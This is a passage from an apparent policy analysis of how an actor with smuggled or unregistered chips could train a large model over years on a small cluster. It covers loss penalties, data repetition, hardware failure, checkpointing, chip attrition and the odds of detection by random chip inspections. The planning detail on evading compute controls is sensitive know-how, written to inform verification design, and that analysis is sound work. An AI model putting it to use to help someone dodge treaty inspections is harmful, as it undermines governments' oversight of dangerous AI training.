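To test their results, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The table compares training a model of this size for longer with enlarging it to suit the extra compute. The times are for 1,000 H100-equivalents.

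| Training compute | Time | Same 70-billion model: tokens | Loss | Enlarged model: parameters and tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 17 days | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 70 billion, 1.4 trillion | 1.974 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 5.6 months | 14 trillion | 1.931 | 238 billion, 4.1 trillion | 1.921 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 4.7 years | 140 trillion | 1.913 | 774 billion, 12.7 trillion | 1.886 |

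Training the small model for ten times as long gives about 80 per cent of the improvement that a larger model would give with the same compute. The tenfold run performs as well as a well-proportioned run with six times the original compute, so 40 per cent of its compute is wasted. A run a hundred times as long performs only as well as a well-proportioned run with 16 times the original compute. Even with unlimited time and text, the 70-billion-parameter model would not match a well-proportioned model trained with 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B.

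An actor with 1,000 chips has no reason to accept this, because its memory can hold the larger models. An actor with 16 chips may have to, but clusters with so little memory are also too slow for extreme overtraining. The 16 chips need almost three years for the first row of the table and 29 years for the second.

A more realistic case is an actor that plans a one-year run and then decides to continue for three. Experiments by Liew and Kato suggest that enlarging the model midway is difficult, so the actor would probably keep the model the same size. By the same formula, three times the training is then worth about 2.6 times the compute, so the actor loses little by not deciding in advance.

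The size of the penalty is uncertain. With the original constants, the 70-billion-parameter model trained for ten times as long is only 0.002 behind the enlarged one, compared with 0.010 under the refit. The refit is more credible, because the original constants imply an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, while Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave roughly 20, and Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to a fitting procedure that had stopped too early. But the refitted constants are also imprecise. The standard error of the 2085 is 1,293. The original runs used at most 500 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions in the table, and *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the formula's predictions get worse the further they reach beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

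Commercial developers overtrain on purpose, because a smaller model costs less to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that 20 tokens per parameter is the best ratio only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. An actor with few chips has the same reason to overtrain, because it will have to run the finished model on the same hardware.

### Repeating data

A slow run needs no more text than a fast run with the same compute. To match Llama 3.1 405B by training the way Meta did, the actor needs 15.6 trillion tokens whether the run takes three months or three years. Overtraining requires more text, and the last row of the table above would take nine times as many tokens as Meta used. An actor that can't collect enough good text has to train the model on the same text for several epochs, or full passes through the data.

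Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, measured what repeated text is worth. Up to four epochs made almost no difference compared with the same amount of new text. Beyond that, the value of each repetition decays. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of repetitions after the first pass, the data is worth

U + U × R* × (1 − exp(−R/R*))

new tokens, with R* at about 15. Four epochs of a trillion tokens are worth 3.7 trillion new ones, and ten epochs are worth 7.8 trillion. Forty epochs are worth only 15 trillion, close to the maximum of about 16 trillion.

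A shortage of text would therefore hinder the example actor but not stop it. With 4 trillion good tokens, it could train for four epochs and lose very little. With only 1 trillion, it would need almost 16 epochs to process as many tokens as Meta did, and those tokens would be worth about 10 trillion new ones. In the refitted loss formula, that raises the loss by as much as losing 30 per cent of the compute would.

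In the formula above, repetition after many epochs becomes useless but does no harm, whereas in the later experiments of *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) the loss eventually started to rise. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this effect with a separate penalty for overfitting, in which the model memorises its training text instead of learning from it. Repeated tokens still help the model as more data would, but the penalty adds to the loss. It grows faster than the number of repetitions, so each further epoch adds a larger penalty than the one before. An actor with little text and a lot of time should therefore stop training at some point or enlarge its dataset.

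*Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) proves for a simple statistical model that the useful number of epochs grows with the logarithm of the dataset's size, and its experiments suggest that language models can also repeat larger datasets more times. Most measurements of repetition come from datasets much smaller than a trillion tokens, so they may underestimate how many epochs are useful in a large run.

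Repetition can even help after pre-training. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that when models were taught to reason from worked examples, many passes over a small set could give better results than one pass over a much larger set, for the same number of training steps. In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model, repeating 200 examples also caused less forgetting of general knowledge.

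### What a small cluster saves on communication

Large clusters spend part of their time moving data between chips, and that share grows with the number of chips working on the same job. *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much data has to be moved for each way of dividing the work.

The simplest way is data parallelism, in which each chip processes its own part of the batch. The chips then have to add up their gradients before the next step, and for this each chip receives about two numbers per parameter, however many chips take part. With N parameters, b tokens in the batch and n chips, the arithmetic per chip is 6Nb/n operations. A chip therefore does

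6Nb/n ÷ 2N = 3b/n

operations for every number it receives. With a batch of 16 million tokens, that is about 2,900 operations on 16,384 chips and 48,000 on 1,000 chips. Real runs combine several ways of dividing the work, so these figures show only the trend: the smaller cluster does 16 times as much arithmetic for the same communication.

Another method, pipeline parallelism, gives each chip a few of the model's layers and passes the data from one chip to the next. Chips at the end of the line wait for the first data to arrive, and those at the start wait for the results to come back. If the line has p chips and the batch arrives in m pieces, the idle share in the basic schedule is

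(p − 1)/(p − 1 + m)

Suppose a batch consists of 1,024 pieces and each line has 16 chips. A cluster of 1,024 chips has 64 lines with 16 pieces each, and the chips are idle 48 per cent of the time. A cluster of 128 chips has eight lines with 128 pieces each, and the idle share falls to 10 per cent. Better schedules can remove most of this waste, but they also need enough pieces per line.

Large clusters could avoid both problems with larger batches, but only up to a point. A batch serves to estimate the direction in which the parameters should move, and once the estimate is good enough, more tokens add little. In a formula that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph take from earlier work, the improvement from one step is

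ΔL = ΔL_max/(1 + b_noise/b)

where ΔL_max is the improvement with an infinitely large batch and b_noise is the critical batch size. A step with the critical batch size achieves half the maximum. With a quarter of that batch size, a developer needs 2.5 times as many steps but only 62 per cent as many tokens. A small cluster can accept the extra steps, while a large one would run short of work for its chips.

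How much the actor gains depends on how close large runs are to the critical batch size, and little published research settles that. Epoch AI suspects that leading developers have measured it but not published the results. One rule, from a 2024 paper that Epoch AI cites, sets the critical size at 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1 405B, that is about 28 million tokens. Meta used smaller batches, so it probably wasted little compute.

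The 1,000-chip actor's total advantage over a run from 2024 is therefore small. When Meta doubled its cluster, each chip lost about 7 per cent of its speed. The actor might save roughly 10 or 20 per cent of its time, which would shorten a three-year run by a few months.

The effect is larger at the frontier. For runs of three months, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that utilisation starts to fall above about 10²⁸ FLOP, and that runs above about 10³¹ FLOP are impossible with current technology. The lower figure is only 20 times the compute of Grok 4. However, it depends heavily on the batch size, and rises to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP under the published rule above.

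The upper limit comes from latency, the minimum time a message takes. Every step involves a fixed sequence of operations that the chips can't do at the same time. For a model with n_layer layers and a message time of t_latency, Epoch AI puts the largest possible number of parameters at

N ≤ (t_train × b)/(80 × n_layer × t_latency)

where t_train is the length of the run. Doubling the run length doubles the largest N and, since compute grows with N², quadruples the largest possible run. For a small cluster, the limit has no practical meaning. With Epoch AI's values of 120 layers and 9 microseconds, latency sets a minimum of about 4 milliseconds per step, while 1,000 H100s need 98 seconds to process one of Meta's largest batches. If communication limits ever make anyone train for longer, it will be the leading developers.

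### Experiments and failed runs

Before the final training run, developers test designs, data mixtures and settings in smaller runs, many of which lead nowhere. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, of which roughly $5 billion went to research and development. Most of that $5 billion paid for experiments and other research rather than the final training runs of released models. An actor that divided its chip time the same way would have less than half of it left for the final run.

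An outsider can probably manage with a smaller share, because it can use other people's published results, such as those of Hoffmann and colleagues. It could also run experiments like theirs. Training a model with 16 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, the upper ends of their ranges, would take 1,000 H100-equivalents less than a day and a half.

If methods keep improving threefold a year, the example actor's best plan is to wait 13 months and then train for 11. While it waits, its chips could do 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of experiments, slightly more than the final run uses, without delaying that run. If progress is slow, the actor should start training at once, and experiments then compete with the run for chips. Setting aside a tenth of the chips for experiments would stretch a 36-month run to 40 months.

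Small experiments don't reveal every mistake, however. Before 2022, many developers followed a rule that favoured very large models and little data. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, the researchers behind the rule had extrapolated from the early part of training runs instead of finished ones. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter. By the refitted formula, a smaller model trained on more data could have reached the same loss with about 60 per cent of the compute. An error of that size wastes more than four months for an actor whose only run takes 11 months.

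A small actor gets few chances to learn from one model and train a better one, as OpenAI could after GPT-3. If it discovers a design flaw six months into a run, it has lost six months, while a developer with ten times as many chips would have found the same flaw in less than three weeks and could try again. Checkpoints limit the damage only if the fault arose during the run, such as a batch of corrupted data. An actor planning a long run would therefore do best to choose conservatively and copy a published model closely, even if that means missing some of the newest methods.

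The growth of reinforcement learning since 2024 makes failed runs less of a problem for a small actor. Because reinforcement learning comes after pre-training, a failed attempt loses only the time since pre-training ended, and the actor can restart from the base model with other settings. If half the total compute goes to reinforcement learning, an 11-month project consists of a base run of five and a half months followed by several shorter runs.

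The actor can also prepare for post-training while pre-training is still running, if it has a few spare servers and an open model of moderate size to practise on. Yuan and colleagues argue that post-training could in principle run on a single server, although the large reinforcement-learning runs of leading developers need far more. Reinforcement learning also reduces the need for text, because the model writes the answers it learns from, but the actor has to supply problems whose answers a program can check.

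On the other hand, this stage needs more experimentation than pre-training. Developers have published less about how to make it work at large scale, so an outsider has less to copy, and results on a small open model may not carry over to a larger one. An actor might finish a good base model after a year and then spend many more months learning how to train it further. A larger cluster would shorten only some of that time. If a task takes the model two hours to attempt, it can run more attempts at once, but each still takes two hours.

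## Hardware failure and wear during long runs

A cluster that trains for three years will break down many times. Most breakdowns only interrupt the run, and the operators restart it from the last checkpoint, perhaps with a spare server in place of a faulty one. Some destroy a chip, which an actor outside the rules may be unable to replace. On a small cluster, interruptions usually waste only a few per cent of the time. Permanent chip losses can set the run back much more, but how much depends on a failure rate that is poorly known.

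### How often a run stops

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports 466 interruptions over 54 days of pre-training Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them, for maintenance or changes to the run. The other 419 were unexpected, about one every three hours.

| Cause | Unexpected interruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 35% |
| The GPU's main memory | 72 | 17% |
| Other GPU faults, such as cooling or on-chip memory | 42 | 10% |
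| Software bugs and dependencies | 56 | 13% |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 8% |
| Unplanned maintenance of a server | 32 | 8% |
| Other server parts | 21 | 5% |
| Unexplained timeouts | 7 | 2% |
| Silent data corruption | 6 | 1% |

Meta attributes about 78 per cent of the 419 to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, so the total isn't a count of broken chips. (The paper prints 30.1 per cent for faulty GPUs, but 148 out of 419 is 35.3 per cent.)

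The 16,384 chips ran for 21 million chip-hours in those 54 days, with one unexpected interruption per 50,000 chip-hours. At the same rate, a 1,000-chip cluster would stop about every two days and a 16-chip cluster about every four months.

Other records allow a check on that rate. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 11 months of data from two Meta clusters, one with about 16,000 A100s and the other with about 8,000. The larger cluster had 6.50 failures per 1,000 server-days and the smaller one had 2.34, with eight chips in each server. The time between failures was inversely proportional to the number of chips, at least for jobs on 32 chips or more, which supports scaling Meta's figure down to 1,000 chips. A survey, *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024), describes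 two older runs: BLOOM's, which lost one or two GPUs a week on a cluster of 384, and that of Meta's OPT-175B, which stopped more than 40 times in two weeks on 992 A100s.

| Run or cluster | Chip-hours per interruption | 1,000 chips would stop every |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 50,000 | 2.1 days |
| Meta's larger research cluster | 30,000 | 1.2 days |
| Meta's smaller research cluster | 82,000 | 3.4 days |
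| BLOOM | 32,000 to 65,000 | 1.3 to 2.7 days |
| OPT-175B | 8,000 | 8 hours |

OPT-175B's cluster is the closest of these in size to the example cluster, and its training run stopped six times as often as Meta's later run. An actor training its first large model should probably expect a rate between the two.

Failure rates also change over time. On Meta's larger research cluster, failures ranged from about 2.5 to 17.5 per 1,000 server-days within a year. A driver bug was the main cause at first, and later a few servers with bad network links pushed the rate up. Kokolis and colleagues also report 7.9 hours between failures for jobs on 1,024 chips, but their overall failure rate implies about 29 hours.

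### The same work brings the same number of failures

If each chip-hour carries the same risk λ of an interruption, a run on n chips for t hours has n × t × λ interruptions on average. For a fixed amount of training compute on a given type of chip, n × t is fixed, so the expected number of interruptions doesn't depend on the run's length. Matching the training compute of Llama 3.1 405B takes 26.6 million H100-hours at 40 per cent utilisation. At Meta's interruption rate, the run would have about 530 interruptions, whether it used 16,384 chips for 68 days or 1,000 chips for three years.

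The slow run loses fewer chip-hours to each interruption because all of a job's chips sit idle until it restarts, and the slow run uses fewer chips. If a restart takes 20 minutes, the large cluster loses 5,500 chip-hours per interruption and the small one loses 330. Over the whole run, the lost time equals 11 per cent of the useful work on the large cluster and 0.7 per cent on the small one.

Some risks grow with the length of a run, however many chips it uses. A power cut or flood can stop the whole site, and a three-year run is likely to be interrupted by more of them than a three-month run. A key engineer is also more likely to leave during a longer run. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* treats site-wide disasters as a bigger worry than failures of single chips, once a developer handles ordinary failures well. An actor can protect the training done so far by regularly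 copying a checkpoint to another site.

### The best interval between checkpoints

After an interruption, the cluster has to repeat whatever it did since the last checkpoint. Saving more often reduces this loss, but if training pauses during each save, frequent saves waste time too. Suppose a save takes c hours and the cluster saves every t hours. Failures are equally likely at any point in the interval, so each one destroys t/2 hours of work on average. The share of time lost is

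L(t) = c/t + n × λ × t/2

The first term is the time spent saving, and the second is the time spent repeating work. Setting the derivative to zero gives

−c/t² + n × λ/2 = 0, so t = √(2c/(nλ))

Engineers call this the Young–Daly formula. With the best interval, both terms are equal and the total loss is √(2cnλ). The formula assumes that saving takes much less time than the average gap between failures.

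Epoch AI calculates that for Llama 3.1, with 2.5 seconds per save, the best interval between saves was about four minutes and the loss was about 2.1 per cent of the training time. Meta reports only that more than 90 per cent of the elapsed time went into useful training, so its actual loss may have been larger. Restarts and maintenance interruptions also took time.

| Time to save a checkpoint | Best interval, 1,000 chips | Time lost | Best interval, 16,384 chips | Time lost |
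|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 16 minutes | 0.5% | 4 minutes | 2.1% |
| 40 seconds | 63 minutes | 2.1% | 16 minutes | 8.5% |
| 5 minutes | 2.9 hours | 5.8% | 43 minutes | 23% |

The row for 40 seconds is the most realistic for the small cluster. Meta could save in 2.5 seconds because its storage accepted 2 terabytes a second. If the actor's storage is slower in proportion to its cluster, saving the same model takes about 40 seconds. The product c × n is then the same as Meta's, and so is the loss of 2.1 per cent, which over three years is a little more than three weeks. A small cluster therefore has an advantage on checkpoints only if its storage is faster than its size would suggest.

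Kokolis and colleagues use five minutes per save for Meta's research clusters. If each restart takes another five minutes, their approximation implies that 1,000 chips would be productive 92 to 95 per cent of the time at the two clusters' failure rates. That would add two to three months to the three-year run.

Better software removes most of this loss. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that keeps backup copies of the training state on other servers, chosen so that one fault is unlikely to destroy both the original and the copy. It saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. After a failure, the run repeats only about one step of work, or 98 seconds for the example cluster with Meta's largest batches. Epoch AI calculates that copying checkpoints between GPUs would let even clusters of several hundred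 million chips keep training, and concludes that hardware failures won't limit the size of runs. Ordinary storage would be enough for a cluster of 1,000 chips.

Simple measures also reduce lost work. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) compares an early run of a 104-billion-parameter model with a run of a 123-billion-parameter model a month later. In the second run, the developers saved progress more often and made jobs save before a deliberate stop. That run lost noticeably less work.

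### Finding the fault and restarting

Quick restarts matter more to a long run than perfect checkpoints. If the actor has few staff and takes 12 hours on average to respond to an interruption, stops every 50 hours lengthen the run by 24 per cent, adding almost nine months to three years of training.

Automation can avoid most of the time lost to failures. During 54 days of training at Meta, only three interruptions needed significant manual work. ByteDance's system kept a three-month job on 9,600 GPUs productive 97 per cent of the time. According to Wan and colleagues, failures with a clear error message usually take about a minute to detect and 2 to 15 minutes to trace to a machine. Failures without one are harder to diagnose. In one case, a job hung and engineers needed more than an hour and a half to find the cause.

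Smaller teams have also coped with hardware failures. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes training a 65-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs, with hardware problems almost every week. The team kept four spare servers beside the 60 in use, replaced faulty servers immediately and restarted from the latest checkpoint. A similar ratio would give the 125 servers in the example about eight spares.

The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) estimates about 215 days of effective pre-training for a model with 40 billion parameters, compared with 180 days for Falcon-180B. Hardware was the most common cause of interruptions, and someone had to resubmit the job by hand each time, although the scheduling software could have restarted it automatically. The team attributed some of the trouble to the cluster being new, because faulty GPUs are more common in the first months, a stage that an actor with older chips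 has already passed.

Developers cause many stops. Wan and colleagues show a 1,000-GPU job that ran for ten days in 28 separate pieces. At Meta's failure rate, such a job would have about five interruptions in that time. The extra stops were at least partly deliberate, because the engineers kept improving the code and the training settings. Bad code can also look like bad hardware. ByteDance traced 41 of the 62 illegal memory accesses in its large jobs over one month to its own users' code. An actor who copies a published recipe and leaves it alone should have fewer interruptions than one who changes methods during the run.

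A few bad servers can cause a disproportionate share of failures. Kokolis and colleagues call these servers lemons, because they pass routine health checks but keep failing under real work. The team used records such as repair tickets and past job failures to find 40 lemons, under 2 per cent of the servers in each of the two clusters they studied. Removing them cut the share of large jobs that failed from 14 to 4 per cent. At a similar rate, a cluster of 125 servers would have about two. Finding them takes weeks of records, which is a problem for a short run but hardly matters in a three-year one.

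### Errors that no one notices

Silent data corruption occurs when a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. In a long run, it is more worrying than an ordinary crash, because training continues and the next checkpoint saves the damage. Going back to the last checkpoint doesn't help if the error came before it.

Meta's six cases in 54 days amount to one per 3.5 million chip-hours. At that rate, the example run would have seven or eight, though Meta could count only the cases it noticed. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) reports that Google saw such errors every week or two while training its Gemini models. Kokolis and colleagues did not study the problem in detail, but in their experience users rarely complained about it.

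*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested real defective servers that a company's monitoring had flagged. It ran the same training on a defective server and a healthy one, using software that makes every calculation repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The pre-training loss stayed similar, but the parameters drifted apart and the two models ended up at different solutions. The similar loss is fairly good news for an actor who only wants a working model, and it also means that the loss curve alone isn't enough to tell whether a chip is faulty.

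Other errors do more harm. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026) injected recurring faults into the training of models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters on a single GPU. Some faults seriously disrupted training, and the effect depended on which bit was wrong and at which stage of the computation. It is unclear how realistic such injected faults are, because earlier studies mostly guessed at the pattern of wrong bits. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* instead used three million simulator-hours to simulate faults in the circuits of a data-centre GPU. The resulting errors often affected several bits at once, and neighbouring calculations together, so tests that flip one random bit may be misleading.

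The problem could get worse as chips age. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) lists ageing circuits among the causes of recurring faults and notes that small errors can accumulate over a training run. In simple data parallelism, an error on one chip also has more effect in a smaller cluster, because the cluster averages the gradients from all its chips. A wrong value from one chip counts about 16 times as much among 1,000 chips as among 16,384.

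On the other hand, a slow run gives the actor time to look for bad chips. ByteDance once needed more than eight hours of stress tests to find the machines behind a silent error. Testing the whole cluster for eight hours every month would take about 1 per cent of the time. If each test found every chip that had gone bad since the last one, no defect would affect more than a month of training, which is one thirty-sixth of a three-year run but a third of a three-month run. Alternatively, the actor could repeat one step in a hundred on different chips and compare the results, which would also take about 1 per cent of the time.

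Some errors that a chip does report are easier to deal with. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025), a field study of A100s and H100s, notes that common training software can skip the affected step, though this somewhat reduces the model's quality. A run like Meta's has about a million steps, so skipping a few hundred should make little difference.

### How many chips fail for good

Nobody has yet observed H100s over seven years of use, because Nvidia only began selling them in 2022. Epoch AI also notes that manufacturers rarely publish failure data. The longest detailed record is from Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs that Oak Ridge National Laboratory ran from 2012 to 2019.

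In *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer*, Ostrouchov, Maxwell and colleagues (2020) analysed more than 100,000 GPU-years of Titan's operation. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had to rework the GPUs three times, twice because of their mechanical assembly and once because of the circuit boards. According to its short summary of the study, which has the same title, GPUs began to fail in 2016 because silver sulfide was corroding a resistor on their boards. Heat and heavy use both raised the risk of failure. GPUs far from the cool air failed more often, and *SSH-Net* (2026), a recent reanalysis, also finds lower survival in the top cage of each cabinet than in the bottom one.

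*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's model of how AI automation could affect the economy, bases the rate at which computing hardware wears out on Titan. It converts an average life of about 2.8 years before failure into a failure rate of roughly 0.3 a year. If that rate applied to the example cluster, only about 400 of the 1,000 chips would still work after three years.

The rate is almost certainly too high. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023), which Ostrouchov co-authored, gives the underlying counts. Of 19,319 GPUs installed before 2016, 4,220 failed in one of the two main ways during the study period. Very few of the newer GPUs failed, so the total is roughly 4,200 failures in 100,000 GPU-years, or about 4 per cent a year. An average life of 2.8 years only makes sense for the GPUs that failed, and dividing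 one by that figure ignores the large majority that were still working when they left service or when the machine shut down.

However, four per cent may be too low for an actor without replacements. The records cover more than 30,000 GPUs for 18,688 places, so Oak Ridge must have installed over 11,000 replacements, far more than the number of recorded failures. It evidently removed many GPUs that had no recorded failure, and some of them would have failed later. Counting every replacement as a loss gives about 11 per cent a year, which is still only a third of the rate in *GATE*.

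Failures among H100s suggest a similar range. In the 54 days Meta recorded, faulty GPUs caused 148 interruptions and faults in their main memory caused another 72. If each interruption had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost 220 of its 16,384 chips, a rate of 9 per cent a year. Many of these chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so the true rate for H100s in their first years is probably lower.

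This may not hold for old chips. Failures on Titan peaked when its chips were around three and a half years old, and memory errors had a second peak later. New chips might get through most of a three-year run before wear sets in, while chips that are already three years old at the start would face it early. Heavy use may also shorten a chip's life. Technicians swapped GPUs about three times as often on the Meta research cluster with the higher failure rate as on the other, and Kokolis and colleagues think heavier workloads may be the reason.

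### What attrition does to a three-year run

With an attrition rate δ, a share exp(−δt) of the chips still works after t years. Adding up the work of the survivors gives the number of chip-years that each original chip contributes on average:

∫ exp(−δs) ds = (1 − exp(−δt))/δ, with s running from 0 to t

This can never exceed 1/δ, so a cluster without replacement chips can supply only a limited amount of training compute, no matter how long it runs. The table shows the results for 1,000 H100-equivalents at 40 per cent utilisation, assuming the actor moves the run to the remaining chips after each loss.

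| Attrition rate | Chips left after three years | Time for an 11-month run | Time for the three-year run | Most compute it can ever do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 10.9 months | 3.0 years | No limit |
| 0.04 a year | 890 | 11.1 months | 3.2 years | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.09 a year | 760 | 11.4 months | 3.6 years | 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 0.3 a year | 410 | 12.7 months | 8.1 years | 4.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

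At a rate of 9 per cent, wear adds about half a year. At a rate of 0.3, it adds five years, and a slightly less efficient cluster would never finish. For example, with the chip-hours that Meta actually used, the run would need 3.5 chip-years from each chip, but each chip contributes at most 3.3. Which rate is right therefore determines whether wear is a minor problem or a firm limit. The evidence suggests that it is a minor problem for runs of up to about three years, at least on fairly new chips. For runs of ten years or more, even the 9 per cent rate is a serious obstacle, and 1,000 chips could never complete the 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used to train Grok 4 at any of the three rates.

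Anyone estimating what a hidden stock of chips could do can treat chip failures as a reduction in the stock's size. At an annual failure rate of 9 per cent, the reduction is about an eighth, so an actor would have to start with about 1,140 chips to do in three years what 1,000 chips would do without failures. At 30 per cent, it would have to start with about 1,520.

Wear matters much less for the shorter runs that make sense when methods improve quickly. If chips wear out only while they work, the optimal run length becomes

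L = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ/g)

If methods improve threefold a year and chips wear only while working, the optimal run length falls from 10.9 months without attrition to 10.5 at 9 per cent attrition and 9.7 at a rate of 0.3. If chips wear just as fast while the actor waits to start, waiting also uses up chips, and the optimum rises to 11.4 and 12.8 months. The effect is larger if methods improve only 1.5-fold a year. With wear only during work, the optimum then falls from 900 days to about 810 at 9 per cent and 670 at 0.3.

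### Spare parts and support

These calculations assume that each failure removes only one chip from the cluster. A typical server holds eight, and if a single failure put the whole server out of use, the loss rate would be eight times as high, or 0.72 a year at 9 per cent attrition per chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips could never do more than 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than half of what the three-year run needs. The actor therefore has to move working chips out of damaged servers and combine them into complete ones. This takes some skill and equipment, but the broken servers also supply other spare parts. Among the lemon servers at Meta, GPUs were the root cause in only 28 per cent of cases, while memory modules accounted for 21 per cent and the connections between a server's components for 15 per cent.

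Controls on AI chips are unlikely to block replacement memory modules, power supplies and drives, which are standard products. Replacement GPUs are harder to get. At 9 per cent annual attrition, maintaining a stock of 1,000 working chips takes about 90 new ones a year. An actor that smuggled in its first 1,000 could perhaps smuggle in 90 more, but one that kept chips from before the rules may have no smuggling channel.

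A developer has little reason to hold GPUs in reserve beyond a few servers for quick swaps, because GPUs contribute more to a run if they are used from the first day than if they sit idle until others fail.

An actor outside the rules also has to work without the manufacturer's support. It can hardly return a smuggled chip under warranty, and its engineers would have to diagnose for themselves the faults that Nvidia helps large customers solve. Kokolis and colleagues thank the company for this kind of help. But once its run works, the actor doesn't need new drivers or features, so it can freeze the software for the whole run, which also avoids the faults that updates introduce.

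Older chips are easier in this respect because their software has matured. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes the early problems of a Korean team that trained the 102-billion-parameter Solar Open model on 60 servers with Nvidia's newer B200 chips. Some standard software didn't yet support the chips. Processing speed also fell from 5,500 to 4,267 tokens per second as the team went from 16 servers to 60, and the drop lasted until the team changed how the servers divided the work.

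### Running costs of older chips

An actor using older chips needs more of them and so pays more for electricity. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, the A100 at 400 and the V100, its main data-centre chip from 2017, at 300. The table is based on the assumptions that servers, networking and cooling double total power use, and that electricity costs 10 US cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Chip | Number with the peak speed of 1,000 H100s | Power | Electricity per year |
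|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,000 | 1.4 megawatts | $1.2 million |
| A100 | 3,200 | 2.6 megawatts | $2.2 million |
| V100 | 7,900 | 4.7 megawatts | $4.2 million |

Even the V100s would use only about $13 million of electricity in three years, which a state could easily pay. A commercial owner would replace them because newer chips do the same work for less, but an actor who can't buy newer chips doesn't have that option.

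The extra failures are a bigger drawback. The 3,200 A100s would fill 400 servers. At the failure rates on Meta's two research clusters, a run on those servers would stop between once and nearly three times a day, or 1,000 to 2,900 times over three years, compared with about 530 times on the H100s. Each restart would also hold up more chips.

Companies often retire hardware long before it stops working, so retirement age is a poor guide to how long an actor could use it. Oak Ridge, for example, shut down its Titan supercomputer in 2019, when the machine's components were about seven years old. Titan was still the twelfth-fastest supercomputer in the world, and HPCwire's *OLCF Bids Farewell to Its Titan Supercomputer* (2019) reports that scientists had been using it productively until then. But many of its GPUs were replacements by that time, and an actor without a supplier could not have kept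 the machine at full strength.

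## How run length affects the chance of detection

An actor that trains for years on chips outside the rules has to avoid detection for years. Whether this helps the verifier (the government or treaty body that checks compliance) depends on how it looks for violations. If it inspects random samples of registered chips, the length of a run hardly matters. If the chips are unregistered, a long run on few chips gives the verifier more time to search but fewer chips to find.

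### Random inspections of registered chips

In Shavit's scheme, inspectors check the model snapshots on a random sample of chips in every round, and a single snapshot from a forbidden run can prove the violation. Using fewer chips for longer does little to lower the chance of detection. If a run takes k times as long on 1/k of the chips, each inspected chip is k times less likely to have taken part, but there are also k times as many rounds of inspection.

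Let b be the share of the owner's chips that the original run uses, and s the number of chips inspected per round. If the original run lasts one round, the chance of detecting a run k times as long is

p(k) = 1 − (1 − b/k)^(ks)

The verifier chooses s, the number of chips to check per round, so that the chance of detecting the original run reaches a target p. This gives s = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − b), where b is the share of the owner's registered chips that the run uses. If the target is 90 per cent and the run uses 1,000 of the owner's 10,000 registered chips, then b is 0.1 and s is ln 0.1/ln 0.9, or about 22 chips per round.

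| Chips in the run | Length in rounds | Chance that an inspected chip took part | Chips inspected during the run | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 22 | 90.0% |
| 500 | 2 | 5% | 44 | 89.4% |
| 100 | 10 | 1% | 219 | 88.9% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1% | 2,185 | 88.8% |

The expected number of hits is b × s, or 2.2, in every row. As k grows, the chance of no hit approaches exp(−bs), which is 11.2 per cent, so stretching the run further would make almost no difference. Shavit varied b from 0 to 0.2 and lengthened the run by up to a hundredfold, and the chance of detection always fell by less than 5 per cent.

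When a run uses a small share of the chips, its length nearly cancels out of Shavit's formula for the number of inspections needed per year, so the verifier doesn't have to guess how long the run will last. The number depends mainly on the compute limit and the combined speed of all the chips. For a world with 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, Shavit estimates that catching a run of 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days of its end would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checks 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance with nuclear treaties, had 280 in 2021.

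A longer run also gives the verifier a chance to act before training ends. In the last row of the table, inspectors have a two-thirds chance of finding the run by its halfway point, whereas in the first row the only inspection comes at the end. But if the rule is a limit on training compute, a snapshot proves a violation only if the chip saved it after the run passed the limit. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers runs of at least twice the limit, and the rounds in the table start when a run passes the limit. A verifier that wants to intervene earlier has to inspect as if the limit were lower.

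### What the sampling result assumes

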